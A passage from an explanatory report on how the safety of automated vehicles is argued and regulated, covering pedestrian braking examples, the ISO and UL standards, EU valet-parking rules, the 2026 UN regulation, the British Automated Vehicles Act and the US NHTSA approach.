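No improvement in the network can remove the danger to a pedestrian who appears only 5 metres ahead of the car. At 30 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres before it begins to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. At 20 km/h, the impact speed would be about 7 km/h. A lower speed limit would therefore prevent most of the harm in this case, but it would make trips slower. This trade-off can be quantified, but society must decide how slowly a car should pass parked vehicles.

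After a software update, the brake tests and the speed limiter's evidence still apply if those parts haven't changed. The staged tests of the camera network and the comparisons with lidar have to be repeated. Once the fleet is operating, the developer can check the assumptions against its data. If the fleet meets a pedestrian of this kind every 2,000 miles instead of every 10,000, the estimated risk is five times as high and the claim needs revision. Nolte and colleagues add that a good safety culture must allow the developer to ground the fleet in severe cases.

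### What the standards ask for

None of the main standards and laws demands that developers exclude all unintended behaviour. They differ in how they define acceptable risk and whether they compare the car with a human driver:

| Document | Exclusion | Risk standard | Comparison with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | No | No unreasonable risk | One possible criterion |
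| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | No | No unreasonable risk from AI components | Left to the analysis of the whole vehicle |
| UL 4600 | No | Acceptable risk, justified by the developer | One possible criterion |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | No | No unreasonable risk | One possible criterion |
| UN rules (voted on in June 2026) | No | No unreasonable risk | Competent and careful driver |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Only for certain collisions in valet parking | No unreasonable risk | Manual driving in comparable services |
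| British Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | No | Acceptably safe | Careful and competent drivers |
| US federal law | No | No unreasonable risk | None specified |

The first four are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can analyse and test the hazardous scenarios they know about. They have to search for the unknown ones, for example on long drives through ordinary traffic, and show that the residual risk from both kinds is acceptably low. Field monitoring continues after release because some scenarios will be discovered only then.

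The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a rough idea of how much remains unknown. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 strange events, and 300 of them are each the only example of their kind, the next strange event has about a 30% chance of being a kind the fleet has never recorded. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous such an event would be, but a developer with this result has little reason to claim that the search is complete.

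ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components themselves, including their data, training and performance in service. Nolte and colleagues note that it presupposes a completed safety analysis of the vehicle but gives no specific method for connecting that analysis to requirements for a network. The standard also does not specify whether other requirements apply to systems that retrain while in use.

UL 4600, an American standard whose principal authors include Koopman, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address. Developers also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service, such as the pedestrian encounter rate in the fragment above. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology or a maximum accident rate, which leaves room for new designs, but much depends on how strict the assessor is.

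ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and validating systems at levels 3 and 4. It replaced a technical report that grew out of the industry paper by Wood and colleagues, and it likewise combines safety by design with testing.

### Two meanings of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by society's moral standards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it more narrowly, as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The risk from a car slightly safer than human drivers would not be unreasonable under the EU definition, but society could still reject the car under ISO's, for instance because it made mistakes that no attentive person would make.

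However, the EU regulation also requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria that take account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. They must address missed detections even when no part has failed. The car must respond appropriately to road works and police officers within its ODD, and anticipate conflicts with pedestrians, including pedestrians hidden from view. A car that repeatedly drove into closed lanes could breach these requirements even if its crash rate were very low.

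One EU rule comes close to requiring exclusion. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The system "shall avoid all collisions" in the direction of travel with road users and obstacles that are in its path, cross it or cut in. This is a realistic aim at low speed, but a car still cannot always stop in time. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², it can stop within 3 metres only if it is travelling at 14 km/h or less.

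The rule's absolute wording makes a collision a breach, but approval still depends on a finite set of tests, such as placing an object behind a curve or on a ramp. The manufacturer also specifies the smallest road user that the system must detect. The authority can therefore approve a system without proof that a collision can't happen.

### The UN, Britain and the United States

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for its first global rules on automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes on identical requirements. Parties to a 1958 agreement, which include the EU and Japan, recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, and each country decides how to apply the rules.

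UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month. But the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to the binding regulation, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

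The rules apply to level 3 automation and above. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft required systems to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than requiring them to match the average driver. Suppose careful drivers cause one injury crash per million miles, while tired or drunk drivers, who drive a tenth of the miles, cause five. The average is then 1.4, so a system that causes 1.2 would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

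An acceptable-risk standard depends heavily on how manufacturers calculate the careful driver's performance. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them use a model of a reference driver, a description of expected behaviour, or both, provided they explain their choice. Neither method would be treated as better. This flexibility is sensible while methods are still developing, but it may allow two authorities to approve quite different levels of safety.

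The evidence has to take the form of a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview from the law firm Covington, describes this as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the regulations as the start of an evolving framework, but not as definitive validation of the technology.

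Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. The Act requires only an "acceptably low" risk of traffic infractions, rather than perfect compliance.

The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the general vehicle standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Federal oversight therefore depends heavily on evidence from vehicles already on the road, as with Waymo's recalls.

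NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requests public comments on the UN draft, including on whether it conflicts with existing American standards. Under the 1998 agreement, the United States is expected to begin a process for incorporating some or all of the rules, but it may decline and explain why. In October 2026, NHTSA sent the UN working group a list of potential chapters, including the safety case, work zones and interactions with emergency responders (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).
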